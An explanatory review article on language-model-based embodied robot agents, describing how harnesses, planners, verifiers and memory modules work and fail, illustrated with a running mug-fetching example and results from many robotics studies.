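# Language models with added memory, planners and tools in embodied agents: how the modules work and how they fail

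## What it means to wrap a language model in modules

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world, usually through a robot body. The concept dates from the late 1980s and, according to *Towards Embodied Agentic AI* (Salimpour, Fu and colleagues, 2025), rested on the idea that intelligent behaviour comes from a body's continuous interaction with its surroundings. Since 2022 roboticists have built many such agents around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text (and, in recent versions, images) to continue its input. Other software usually stores what the cameras recorded, breaks instructions into steps, turns the model's output into motor commands and checks the result. Each of these components is a module, meaning something outside the language model that changes the model's input or what happens to its output.

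A user in an office might type "bring the red mug from the kitchen to my desk" to a wheeled robot with one arm. A language model can describe how to do this in a few sensible sentences. Whether the mug arrives also depends on where the robot looks, what it has stored about the kitchen, how it grips the handle and whether the system detects a failed grip.

Researchers disagree about how much the modules add. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, argues that whether an agent has a memory module often matters more than which language model it uses, citing evidence from a simulated town, the game Minecraft and a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to steer a robot arm and recommend relying on the model's own visual reasoning over handcrafted plans and skills. Both may be right,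 since they concern different modules and different environments.

### The model alone, and what an agent adds

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a function from a context to an output, y = LM(c). The context c is everything the model receives for one decision, which may include text, images or video. Nothing carries over to the next call. The interface for calling Anthropic's models is likewise "stateless", according to the company's documentation page *working with messages*. A program must therefore send the whole conversation again with every new message, which is why a chatbot can appear to remember the previous question.

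A language model alone also has no connection to the robot's surroundings. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a kitchen robot whose user has spilled a drink. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is reasonable advice in general but useless if the kitchen has no vacuum cleaner or the robot cannot work one. Roboticists use the term "grounding" for connecting words and plans to the objects, places and abilities that exist in the scene.

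Pan and colleagues describe an agent as one or more model calls wrapped in interaction with something external. The agent keeps some record of where the task stands, takes in feedback, and chooses whether to go on, ask, check or stop. The software that makes this possible is the harness, which builds the model's input, runs its commands, returns the feedback and selects what to keep. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

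The term "harness" is new and loosely defined. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some researchers use "scaffold" for what programmers assemble before a run (the standing instructions, the tool definitions) and "harness" only for what executes it. In practice the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run, so the distinction is hard to maintain, and the broad sense of "harness", which covers both, is more useful.

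Sources differ on how much authority the harness should have. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model does all the reasoning and the harness "does not second-guess model outputs". Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, adds a component that checks what the model proposes before it is executed. Xu's arrangement looks like the better default for a robot, because a bad command can break something before anyone reads it.

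An agent's performance depends on both the model and its harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness, rather than a model with accessories. Anthropic likewise says that an evaluation of "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. If a robot fetches the mug in eight attempts out of ten, the 80% success rate applies to that combination, and the same model could score quite differently in another harness.

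### One turn of the loop

An agent works in cycles. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes the core of each cycle as sampling an action from the model's distribution, given an instruction, an observation and whatever the memory module retrieved. The fuller version below takes its goal term from Du and its check before execution from Xu. Here g is the goal, t is the cycle number, and s is the true state of the world, which the agent never sees in full.

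```
observe     oₜ = O(sₜ)
assemble    cₜ = C(Mₜ, oₜ)
decide      aₜ ~ π(a | g, cₜ)
check       âₜ = V(aₜ, cₜ)
execute     sₜ₊₁, fₜ = E(sₜ, âₜ)
store       Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, oₜ, âₜ, fₜ)
```

The cycle begins with an observation o, which covers only part of the world. For example, the robot's camera may show a corridor but not the kitchen. The memory module, C, then selects from the store M and combines the selection with the observation to make the context c. If the store holds a note that the red mug was on the draining board at ten past nine, but C doesn't select it, the note can't affect this decision.

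The model then produces an action. The symbol π stands for a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, and the wavy line means "drawn from", so the same context can yield different actions. Usually the action is a tool call, a structured request to run a function (the tool), such as "drive to the kitchen" or "move the gripper to this position". A skill is a reusable unit of behaviour that the agent can call by name, such as picking up an object. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies "skill" only to experience that the agent has stored for reuse, usually after a test.

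V is a verifier, a component that checks whether a step or task succeeded or whether a step should run. At this point in the cycle, V checks whether the step should run. It can test preconditions, which must be true for the step to work. For example, the gripper must be empty before it can grasp the mug. E stands for the tools acting on the world. It returns a changed world and feedback f, which might be a motor reading, an error message or a second verifier's result for the postcondition (the mug is now in the gripper). If V rejects the action, the agent doesn't move and the rejection becomes the feedback.

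Finally, U updates the store. Du stresses that a good U summarizes, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries as well as adding new ones. Stored entries shape the agent's later decisions, which determine what it stores next, so one bad entry can distort many steps.

The planner turns the goal into an ordered set of steps. It may be the model itself, a separate model call or a classical search program. It has no line of its own in the notation, but it replaces g with the current step, such as "find the mug". An episode is a run of cycles from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The success rate is the share of episodes in which every condition of the task holds at the end. Researchers test a module by ablation, which means removing or changing it while keeping the others fixed, then comparing success rates.

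### Three systems from 2022

The loop took shape in robotics through three Google robotics projects within about six months. In April, Ahn and colleagues presented SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed set of trained skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At every step, SayCan combined the language model's rating of each skill as a next step with a learned estimate of whether the skill could succeed from where the robot stood. It then ran the skill with the highest combined score.

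On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct and 74% of its executions successful. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning success fell by only 3 points while execution success fell by 14, an early sign that a robot can plan correctly and still fail to carry out the plan. When a learned policy received the full instruction directly, it completed none of the tasks, so the language model was still essential.

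SayCan received information about the world only through its success estimates at the current step, so it could miss the fact that a skill had just failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, July 2022) filled much of this gap in feedback by writing the feedback into the model's context as text. Depending on the set-up, the text came from a success detector, a list of recognized objects, a description of the scene or a person answering the robot's question.

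In a simulated tabletop test with noise deliberately added to the camera image and the arm's placements, the system had to put blocks into bowls of matching colour. It succeeded in 56% of episodes when the model received only the list of objects, in 70% when it also received success reports, and in 82% when a running description of the sub-goals already achieved replaced those reports. But on a task that put all the blocks in one named bowl, the success rate fell from 52% to 46% with success reports. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so that drop is only three episodes and may be due to chance.

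*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, September 2022) changed the model's output to Python programs that call perception and control functions. In the paper's example, the instruction is to move a coke can a bit to the right. A planner that chooses from a fixed list of skills outputs "pick up", "move a bit right" and "place", and the middle step fails unless someone has already built a skill for it. The generated program closes the gripper on the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves there and lets go. A program can also contain a feedback loop, such as "keep moving until the apple is visible", which runs without another call to the model. Before running a program, the harness checked it for a few risky constructions, including import statements.

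Li and colleagues trace the later development. Language models began to write the reward functions and simulated scenes used to train other robot policies, and then to keep libraries of working code. In 2026, general-purpose coding agents from software engineering began working in robot environments with few changes.

### Who chooses the movement

A separate line of work trained vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. Salimpour and colleagues call one VLA, RT-2, a breakthrough. Its makers trained it on robot trajectories together with image-and-text tasks from the internet. As VLAs became available and general models grew stronger, designers could choose which component decides how the arm moves. Wu and colleagues sort robotic harnesses into three divisions of labour according to that choice.

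In a tool-as-policy or code-as-policy harness, the language model plans, and fixed tools or generated code carry out the plan. To fetch the mug, the model might call a detector that returns the mug's position, a grasp calculator that proposes where to put the fingers, and a motion planner that computes a path. Engineers can inspect each result.

In a model-as-policy harness, the language model still plans, but a learned policy such as a VLA acts. For example, the planner issues the instruction "pick up the red mug" and the VLA carries it out using the camera images. SayCan is also a model-as-policy harness, since its skills were trained networks.

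In a frontier-model-as-policy harness, a general-purpose model with no training for the specific robot chooses its movements. The harness still uses conventional software. In Wu and colleagues' usual set-up, GPT-6 Astra outputs a target position for the gripper, and inverse kinematics, a standard calculation, converts that position into joint angles.

Real systems mix these. Li and colleagues' Harness VLA, for example, has a planner that can call either hand-written movement functions or a VLA, and can retry the VLA if it fails. Salimpour and colleagues instead classify systems by the model's role in the wider system: a one-shot translator of commands, an interactive agent that calls tools, a coordinator of several agents or robots, or the policy itself. Their scheme suits someone fitting a model into existing robot software. Classifying systems by which component chose the movement is more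 useful for tracing a failure, because it narrows down the possible sources of a missed grasp.

### What changes when the output moves things

Most of what engineers know about harnesses comes from agents that edit text and code. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) argues that harnesses are hard to move to robots because code is discrete and symbolic, while physical execution is continuous, partly random, and limited by the robot's shape and calibration, physical contact, and safety requirements.

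First, an embodied agent sees only part of its world. A software agent can often print the value of any variable in the program it is repairing, but a robot has to infer the state of the kitchen from its sensors, and a mug behind the kettle doesn't appear in the image. Du likens an agent's memory to what decision theorists call a belief state, an internal summary that stands in for the part of the world the agent cannot see. The summary can be wrong, and the agent gets no signal when it goes out of date.

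Physical effects are also hard to undo. A robot that breaks a mug can't restore it the way a programmer restores an earlier version of a file. Xu ranks actions by how reversible they are, from harmless queries to permanent changes, and recommends more checking as the stakes rise.

Results that Li and colleagues report from Embodied First Exam, a benchmark of coding agents on simulated robots, give some idea of how much these two limits reduce success. GPT-6 Astra, running inside OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 28% of the default tests on 391 core tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and could not reset the scene. It was also tested with two kinds of help that a real robot doesn't get. A query that returned the exact state of every object raised the pass rate to 45%, unlimited returns to saved states raised it to 53%, and both together raised it to 68%. On these tasks, being able to return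 to saved states helped more than knowing the exact state of every object.

Knowing exact positions helps little once fingers touch objects. In the same benchmark, querying exact states rescued 21% of 91 failures at stages that needed precision, while a plain rerun that only hid the success signal rescued 19%. Small differences in friction, angle or starting position change what happens at contact, so only repeated trials can show how reliable a program is.

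The last difference from a conversation is that the world can change while the model computes its answer. The robot may still be rolling, or a colleague may take the mug it was going to pick up. The action aₜ is therefore based on the observation oₜ but takes effect in a later state of the world. One remedy is asynchronous execution, in which the harness starts the next model call while the current movement is still under way. The model then has to choose an action for a state that it can only predict.

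For these reasons, it is harder to verify that a task is done than it is in software. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. No database records whether the mug is on the desk, so a camera, model or person must check. The instruction also leaves out many of the requirements, such as that the mug should stand upright and that any coffee already in it should stay there.

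### One way each part can lose the mug

The red mug task involves every part of the loop. The failures below are illustrative, and each can occur while all the other parts work as designed.

| Part | Place in the loop | Job on this task | One possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception tool | O | Find the mug in the camera image | Labels a red bowl as the mug |
| Memory | C, U | Recall where the mug last stood | Returns yesterday's note; the mug is now in the dishwasher |
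| Planner | g | Order the steps | Leaves out opening the cupboard before reaching inside |
| Motion tool | E | Move the gripper to a position | Takes coordinates measured from the camera as if measured from the robot's base, and the fingers close on air |
| Skill | E | Pick up the mug | Grips the rim of a wet mug, which slips |
| VLA, where the design has one | E | Turn images and "pick up the red mug" into motion | Reaches for a blue mug that resembles its training examples |
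| Verifier | V, f | Confirm that the gripper holds the mug | Passes an image in which the mug stands behind the gripper |
| Language model | π | Choose the next action | Declares the task finished at the kitchen door |
| Harness | The whole cycle | Carry information between the parts | Trims the oldest text to save space, and the word "red" goes with it |

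## Planners: turning an instruction into executable steps

A planner receives an instruction, a description of the scene and a list of what the robot can do. It has to turn "Go and get the mug" into steps that other software can run, such as `pick_up(red_mug)`, which works only if the robot has that function and the scene has an object with that name. Designers have mostly asked language models for one of three outputs: the next skill, a program, or a formal problem for a separate search program to solve.

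### Choosing one skill at a time

SayCan, the kitchen robot from 2022, takes an instruction, the skills chosen so far and the current camera view, and returns one skill from a fixed menu. Ahn and colleagues derive its rule from a simple assumption. A skill that fails makes no progress, and a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability that it was the right one to choose. The chance that a skill moves the task forward is then proportional to a product:

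```
p(progress | i, s, ℓ)  ∝  p(success | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)
```

Here i is the instruction, s is the current state and ℓ is the skill's short description. The language model supplies p(ℓ | i) by scoring each description as the next line of a plan. It can't invent a skill that the robot lacks because it only scores the listed descriptions. The other factor, the success estimate, comes from a value function, a network trained by trial and error with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

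Suppose the robot is at the user's desk when it is told to fetch the red mug from the kitchen. The numbers below are invented.

| Skill | Model's score | Estimated success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the red mug | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the desk | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

If the robot followed the language model's scores alone, it would try to pick up a mug that isn't in view. Because SayCan multiplies each score by an estimate of success, the robot goes to the kitchen instead. SayCan then adds "go to the kitchen" to the prompt and scores the menu again. With the mug now in view, the success estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.80. If the model score were 0.60, the product would be 0.48, the highest on the menu. The cycle ends when "done" gets the highest score.

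Without the success estimates, human raters judged 67% of plans correct instead of 84%. The estimates mattered most when the right step depended on the robot's situation. On the 11 instructions written to test awareness of the current state, removing them reduced the number of correct plans from seven to two.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. On long instructions, SayCan usually failed by choosing "done" too early, for example after bringing only one of two requested objects. It can also miss a failed grasp, because it adds the chosen skill to the prompt whether or not the skill worked. After failing to pick up a mug, it may still choose "go to the desk", which has a high success estimate with or without the mug.

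Many newer agents replace the scored menu with tool calls, and the model sees the result of each call before it chooses the next.

### Writing a program

In the second design, the model receives the instruction and a description of the available perception and control functions, and writes code that calls them. Li and colleagues find that code does better than a plan in words when a task involves numbers, geometry, loops or search, because an interpreter or solver does the calculation. In PRoC3S, one of the systems they describe, the model writes a function with open parameters, such as where on the desk to put the mug. The system samples values for these parameters and tests each one in simulation for reach, collisions and grasp. It goes back to the model only if none of them work, and then reports the most common violations.

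The form of the program seems to matter too. Li and colleagues report an experiment with RHO, a system whose coding agents improve robot programs over many trials. Programs spread over several files succeeded in 70% of episodes on a set of simulated arm tasks, compared with 64% for single-file programs. Behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's actions in a branching structure of checks and fallbacks, succeeded in 34%. However, a different language model generated the behaviour trees, so the last comparison is weak.

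A program fails when it needs a function that doesn't exist or a branch that the model didn't write. If no function can detect liquid, the program can't tell that a mug is full and needs to be kept level. If there is no branch for the handle slipping, the robot continues to the desk with an empty gripper.

### Writing a problem for a classical planner

The third design leaves the ordering of steps to conventional search. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a notation that describes actions by their preconditions and effects, along with a starting state and a goal. In PDDL, picking up an object might look like this:

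```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?x ?place)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (robot-at ?place) (on ?x ?place))
  :effect       (and (holding ?x)
                     (not (hand-empty)) (not (on ?x ?place))))
```

In *LLM+P* (2023), people supply such action descriptions, and the language model translates the user's request into a starting state and a goal. For the mug, the starting state might contain `(robot-at desk)`, `(hand-empty)` and `(on red-mug counter)`, and the goal would be `(on red-mug desk)`. A classical planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Any plan it finds will include driving to the counter, because `pick-up` requires the robot to be there.

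That guarantee applies only to the problem as written. If the mug is listed as being on the counter but is really in the dishwasher, the planner will still return a valid plan for picking it up from the counter. The planner also treats any fact missing from the starting state as false, so if the language model omits a fact, a solvable task may appear impossible.

Language models can also attempt the search themselves, and they have improved quickly. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine of them with the classical planner Fast Downward in five PDDL domains, and the best two solved 63.4% of the problems. Four months later, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reported the finding stated in its title. Speed, cost and the certainty that each step's preconditions hold are now stronger reasons to use a classical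 planner than the problems language models can't solve.

Even a valid order of steps may be physically impossible for a robot, for example because a kettle blocks the only grasp. Task and motion planning searches for the order of actions together with the positions, grasps and paths that carry them out. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) tested whether language models could take over parts of this search. It started from PDDLStream, which extends PDDL with functions that generate candidate positions or paths and certify them, for example as stable or collision-free.

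Mendez-Mendez built 16 planners by replacing parts of two engineered planners with a language model. The model took over the search for action order, the choice of positions, or both, and when it did both it used either separate calls or a single call. Each version ran with and without extended reasoning. The engineered system checked every proposal and returned the reasons for any failure. The 13,750 evaluations covered three models and three kinds of task: reaching a blocked box, packing boxes into a small area, and coordinating two rovers. Each planner had 300 seconds per problem.

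Overall, the engineered planners were faster and succeeded more often than the versions with language models. Extended reasoning rarely helped. The version without it did as well or better in 129 of 132 pairings, because a quick guess followed by a formal check made better use of the 300-second limit. Most failures were time-outs, but models also classified some solvable problems as unsolvable.

Models without extended reasoning did worse at the symbolic part of the task when the prompt included geometric detail. They tried to pick up boxes before moving to them, or applied actions to the wrong object. The added geometry is the likely cause, because the prompts for ordering the actions otherwise contained the same information. When a model had to write the PDDLStream description itself, it sometimes left out the requirement to avoid collisions, or wrote a starting state that already satisfied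 the goal.

These results come from small, fast models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini), and stronger ones would probably solve more problems. The main comparison also gave every planner a finished formal description, which takes substantial engineering effort to write. It therefore tested language models on the work that classical planners already do best. Where a good formal description exists, it makes sense to have the language model translate the request and a classical planner search for the plan.

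### Where plans go wrong

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that runs a model's plans in household simulators and sorts the errors by type. The table below adapts its error types to the mug example and adds one for output that software can't read.

| Error | Example | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | The plan picks up `coffee_cup`, but the scene contains only `red_mug` | Compare each name with the list of objects |
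| Unmet precondition | The plan is complete, but the gripper is already holding a sponge | Read the gripper's state before the step |
| Wrong order | The robot reaches into the cupboard and then opens it | Trace preconditions and effects through the plan |
| Missing step | The plan never opens the cupboard | The same trace |
| Unparseable output | A missing bracket makes the tool call unreadable | Run a parser |

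These classes overlap, because a missing step or a wrong order also shows up as an unmet precondition when the plan runs. The cause still matters because it determines the repair, which may be to insert a step, swap two steps, or observe the environment again if the plan assumed something false about it.

The models that Li, Zhao and colleagues tested in 2024 often left out steps that people don't bother to mention, such as standing up before walking or opening a container before taking something out. They also added steps for goals already achieved. *EmbodiedEval* (2025) describes similar behaviour in agents that work from images. For example, they confidently described objects that weren't there and repeatedly tried to pick up the same thing.

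Unreadable output is the easiest of these errors to detect, but reports often count it together with others. For example, in two of 20 trials (10%) of *Lang2Manip* (2025), a tool that connects a language model to a motion planner, the plan had malformed JSON (a text format for structured data), missing arguments or an inconsistent order of actions.

Demirhan and Zadrozny (2026) entered a 2025 competition built on the Embodied Agent Interface, which scores four stages: interpreting the goal, splitting it into subgoals, ordering the actions, and predicting what each action requires and changes. Their paper, *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning*, separates format errors from grounding errors. A format error is output that doesn't parse or lacks a required field. A grounding error is well-formed output that names an object that isn't present or an action the simulator doesn't offer.

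Demirhan and Zadrozny's harness repaired only format errors. When an output failed the format check, the harness repeated the prompt with a request to correct the structure. Grounding errors still reached the evaluator and remained common. Typically, the model used a plausible but wrong name for an object, and later stages reused that name. Demirhan and Zadrozny don't count the errors in each class.

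In the BEHAVIOR simulator, the system scored 83 for action sequences that could run and 75 for sequences that achieved the goal, so some plans could run but did not achieve the goal. The system scored 78.7 on interpreting goals in BEHAVIOR but only 22.1 in VirtualHome, a second simulator. Demirhan and Zadrozny attribute this gap to the environments, since the pipeline was the same. But they used GPT-4.1 for BEHAVIOR and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for VirtualHome, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

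Training on the task removes many of these errors. The best entry used fine-tuned Qwen3 models and scored 98.0 for action sequencing in BEHAVIOR and 82.6 in VirtualHome. Its weakest result was 65.4 in VirtualHome for goal interpretation, which means working out what the user wanted.

### Planning once or revising along the way

Even a correct plan can fail when the gripper misses. In *VLCP*, Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to let the model rewrite its program during an episode. GPT-5.5 writes a short Python function that controls a simulated arm. After every 50 control steps, the model receives new camera images, the objects' positions and a record of what the last function did, then writes a new function. In the comparison condition, it writes one function at the start, which runs for the whole episode.

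The system completed 20 of 57 tasks (35.1%) with rewriting and two (3.5%) without it. Both conditions used the same tasks, model, simulator, control interface and number of episodes. In both, the simulator supplied exact object positions, and the function received fresh sensor readings at every control step. The difference therefore comes from revising the program and from the extra model calls and images that revision involves.

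Individual episode records show how rewriting helped. In 15 of the 55 pick-and-place episodes with a failed grasp (27.3%), the agent later recovered and lifted the object, after a median of three rewrites. All 778 blocks of control code parsed and compiled, so format errors had disappeared.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, partly because each task ran only once per condition. Naouali and colleagues state that the confidence intervals don't overlap in any of the three groups of scenes, but intervals recalculated from their success rates overlap in two of them. The pooled intervals (24% to 48% and 1% to 12%) don't overlap. The prompt may also have put the single function at a disadvantage. Its worked examples each cover one phase of a task, such as closing the gripper, which suits a function that runs for 50 steps better than one that must finish the whole task.

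Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, made a similar comparison with larger steps. In their system, URAI, a coding agent writes robot tools before the test. One pick-and-place tool covers the approach, grasp, transfer, release and retreat. During an episode, a second agent chooses a tool, sees the result and chooses again.

Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra first inspected the scene and made dry runs, then wrote a single program that called the tools and could branch on their results. This approach succeeded in 12 of 50 simulated episodes (24%). With the same tools, tasks and starting conditions, the two models succeeded in 28 of 50 (56%) when they decided what to do after each tool call. Half of the difference came from a block-swapping task, in which the program approach succeeded in one of ten episodes and step-by-step decisions in nine of ten. Without that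 task, the counts were 11 and 19 out of 40.

The URAI result probably arose because models make better decisions after seeing the result of a movement than before it. More model output doesn't explain the result. Claude Opus 5.5 produced about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per episode when it decided along the way and 38,000 when it wrote the program in advance. GPT-6 Astra produced almost the same number either way.

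The size of each step also matters. When Ge and colleagues had four models control the robot's fingertips directly, one target position at a time, the models succeeded 18% of the time, against 53% with the tools. Excluding the block-swapping task, for which the tools included a ready-made placing procedure, the figures were 22.5% and 42.5%. The study doesn't count the time and tokens spent writing the tools.

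Neither comparison included programs that coding agents had debugged over many full simulated trials before use, so neither rules out this approach, which saves time during the task itself.

When models can revise their plans freely, weaker ones especially may repeat actions or drift from the task. In *Bridging Thought and Action* (Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues, 2026), the model therefore writes a list of tool calls first. The harness stores the list and blocks any call that departs from it, unless the system explicitly replans. In the hardest of the paper's simulated tasks, a robot follows a user, memorizes a place with a red shelf and later leads the user back there. The open model GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 6 of 20 trials with prompting alone, 7 with a stored plan and 11 when the harness enforced the plan. GPT-4o rose from 11 successes to 15 with a stored plan, and enforcement did not improve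 this further.

Mahmud and colleagues treat these small samples as indicative only. Their tasks also consist mostly of answering questions and driving to places, where a plan is less likely to go out of date than in grasping an object with fingers. Enforcing a plan seems most useful when the model is more likely to stray from it than the surroundings are to change. A strong model may not need a written plan. Wu and colleagues compared explicit with implicit planning in their Embo-Harness experiments, and they recommend relying on GPT-6 Astra's own reasoning.

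### Checking and probing before acting

Revising a plan after it fails can't undo some damage, such as a broken mug. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind SayCan) presents NeSyRo, a planner that looks for missing information before it acts. The language model first writes a specification of the task and a program. A logic solver then checks the program against the specification and returns any violation for correction.

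NeSyRo then checks each skill in the program in turn. Much as SayCan does, it multiplies a small language model's estimate of how plausible the skill is in the situation by a second number, which is 1 if a PDDL planner can fit the skill into a valid plan given what the robot has observed, and 0 if it can't. When the product falls below a threshold, NeSyRo writes a probe, a short program that gathers the missing information. For example, the robot may check whether a drawer is locked before opening it. The probe goes through the same checks, and its result lets the model rewrite the doubtful part of the main program.

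On a real robot arm with incomplete information about the scene, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5% of trials, compared with 10.6% for Code as Policies, the 2022 method of writing a program directly. NeSyRo took 7 irreversible actions, and Code as Policies took 53. Having a language model review the code before execution reduced Code as Policies' irreversible actions to 29, but its success rate remained 10.6%. The review couldn't supply facts that the robot had never observed.

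Results in simulation also suggest that much of NeSyRo's advantage came from the probes. When all the relevant information was available from the start, Code as Policies succeeded in 90% of trials that involved moving objects, close to NeSyRo's 95%. With more than half of the essential information missing, Code as Policies succeeded in 25% and NeSyRo in 70%. The advantage persisted with a stronger model. On long simulated tasks with incomplete information, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded in 45% of trials with Code as Policies and 75% with NeSyRo.

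NeSyRo depends on people to list each skill's preconditions and effects in advance, so it can't check for a condition that nobody wrote down. Even a correctly chosen step can fail if the arm isn't precise enough. In real-robot tasks that required pressing a light switch, NeSyRo succeeded in 20% of trials, and complete information about the scene didn't raise that figure.

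## Memory: what the agent keeps and what it loses

Suppose a robot passes a red mug on the draining board at ten past nine, and the user asks for it at ten o'clock. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to give it the record of that sighting. Results differ on how elaborate the memory system needs to be. On one memory benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than people did, although it had no memory store beyond its own conversation. On another, adding a structured store raised a smaller model's success rate by more than 20 points.

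### Four kinds of memory

| Memory | How the harness writes it | Form | How the model reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current episode | Appends each observation, action and result | A conversation of text and images | All of it arrives with every call | The cupboard is open and the mug isn't inside |
| Past episodes | Saves a log of each episode | Text, sometimes with images | A search returns a few similar logs | On Monday the user called the red mug "my favourite" |
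| Map of places and objects | Updates an object's entry after each sighting or move | A graph or table of objects and relations | A query by object or room | Red mug, on the draining board, 09:10 |
| Skills and lessons | Adds code or a note after a task, sometimes after a test | Functions and written rules | A program imports the function, or the note joins the prompt | Grip this mug by the handle, because the wet rim slips |

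*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes Embodied-Memorizer, a system that keeps a graph of objects, a list of events and a set of captioned images. After each step, the model receives the current image, the last action and its result, and chooses what to write to memory before it receives the later task.

The graph holds only the latest known state. Relations that can't be true together, such as "in", "on" and "held by", form a family. When a new relation r arrives for an object v, the system updates the object's set of relations R:

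```
Rₜ(v) = (Rₜ₋₁(v) \ F(r)) ∪ {r}
```

F(r) is the set of stored relations that conflict with r, and the backslash means "without". If the robot sees the mug on the desk, the system deletes "on the draining board" but keeps the mug's colour. The system only appends to the event list, so a failed attempt to open a locked drawer stays available however old it is. When a task arrives, the model queries one or more of the stores. The search looks for matching names and rooms, then for matching words, and compares meanings only if it still has too few results.

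Building a memory takes model calls, even if no later task uses it. In *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the resources needed both to write a memory and to use it. Their 53 simulated tasks allow text, visual and spatial records.

### How a fact gets lost

A robot looking for a sponge may pass a mug on the draining board and never store its location, because nobody has mentioned a mug. Before building their benchmark, Liang, Zhong and colleagues inspected 100 failed runs by two models in household simulators. They attributed 35 to forgotten visual details and 31 to a failure to record what an action had revealed, such as that a cabinet was locked. Another 18 came from overlooked changes and 7 from a failure to generalize from earlier experience. The same team later proposed a memory system, so its classification of the failures deserves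 some caution.

A harness can also store the fact and then lose it when summarizing. The system in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps a rolling summary that compresses finished stages and preserves detail for the current and next ones. This saves space, but a reasonable summary of a finished stage, such as "searched the kitchen", leaves out the draining board.

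Summarizing an agent's memory can hurt a small model's performance even when the summaries keep the key information. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025), a study of simulated household robots, replaced full logs of past episodes with summaries. GPT-4o's success rate stayed at 83.3%, but that of the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.3% to 43.3%. The summaries left out the sequences of actions, which the small model had probably been using as worked examples.

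The search can also miss a stored fact. In the same study, the search compared the wording of the current instruction with that of earlier ones. The right log was among the top three results 86.1% of the time and among the top five 96.5%. Returning more logs makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also gives the model more to sort through. Every model succeeded less often as the number of logs grew, even though the experiment always included the right one.

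If someone moves a mug while the robot isn't looking, the robot's map is wrong until it looks again, and no update rule can prevent that. Agents also make mistakes when they have evidence of the move. GPT-5.4-mini was given the complete history as text, but it still made an avoidable error, such as going to the old location, in 63.6% of the episodes whose history showed an object both before and after a change. The system in *HiMe* (2026) updates outdated entries and deletes wrong ones, which addresses the second problem but not the first.

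Finally, the entry may have been false from the start. If the gripper closes beside the mug and a faulty check passes the grasp, the agent stores a success that never happened. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case among coding agents that practise on simulated robots and save code and notes for later tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had no outside judge, so it built its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 episodes. In the three episodes that failed, the object happened not to have moved at all. The detector later passed 699 attempts, and 91% of those passes were wrong.

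The detector also decided when to stop, so 637 of those attempts ended without another try at the grasp. The agent saved the verdict as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up but without that detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Scores often varied widely between repeated runs in this study, so the detector may not account for the whole gap.

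### Keeping the whole episode in the context

The simplest remedy for several of these losses is to keep everything, which is practical on the benchmark *RoboMME* (2026). Its 16 simulated tabletop tasks can't be solved from the current image alone. The robot may have to count repetitions, follow a cube hidden under a container that then moves, pick out an object shown earlier, or copy a demonstrated motion. Each task has 50 test episodes, 800 in total.

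In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on all of them without training it on the benchmark. (A VLM, or vision-language model, accepts images as well as text.) At each step, the model output a position and orientation for the gripper and a command to open it, close it or leave it alone. A motion planner then moved the arm there.

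The harness recorded a clip F between one decision and the next and kept a sample of its n frames:

```
Sₖ(F) = { fⱼ : j ≡ 0 (mod k) } ∪ { fₙ₋₁ }
```

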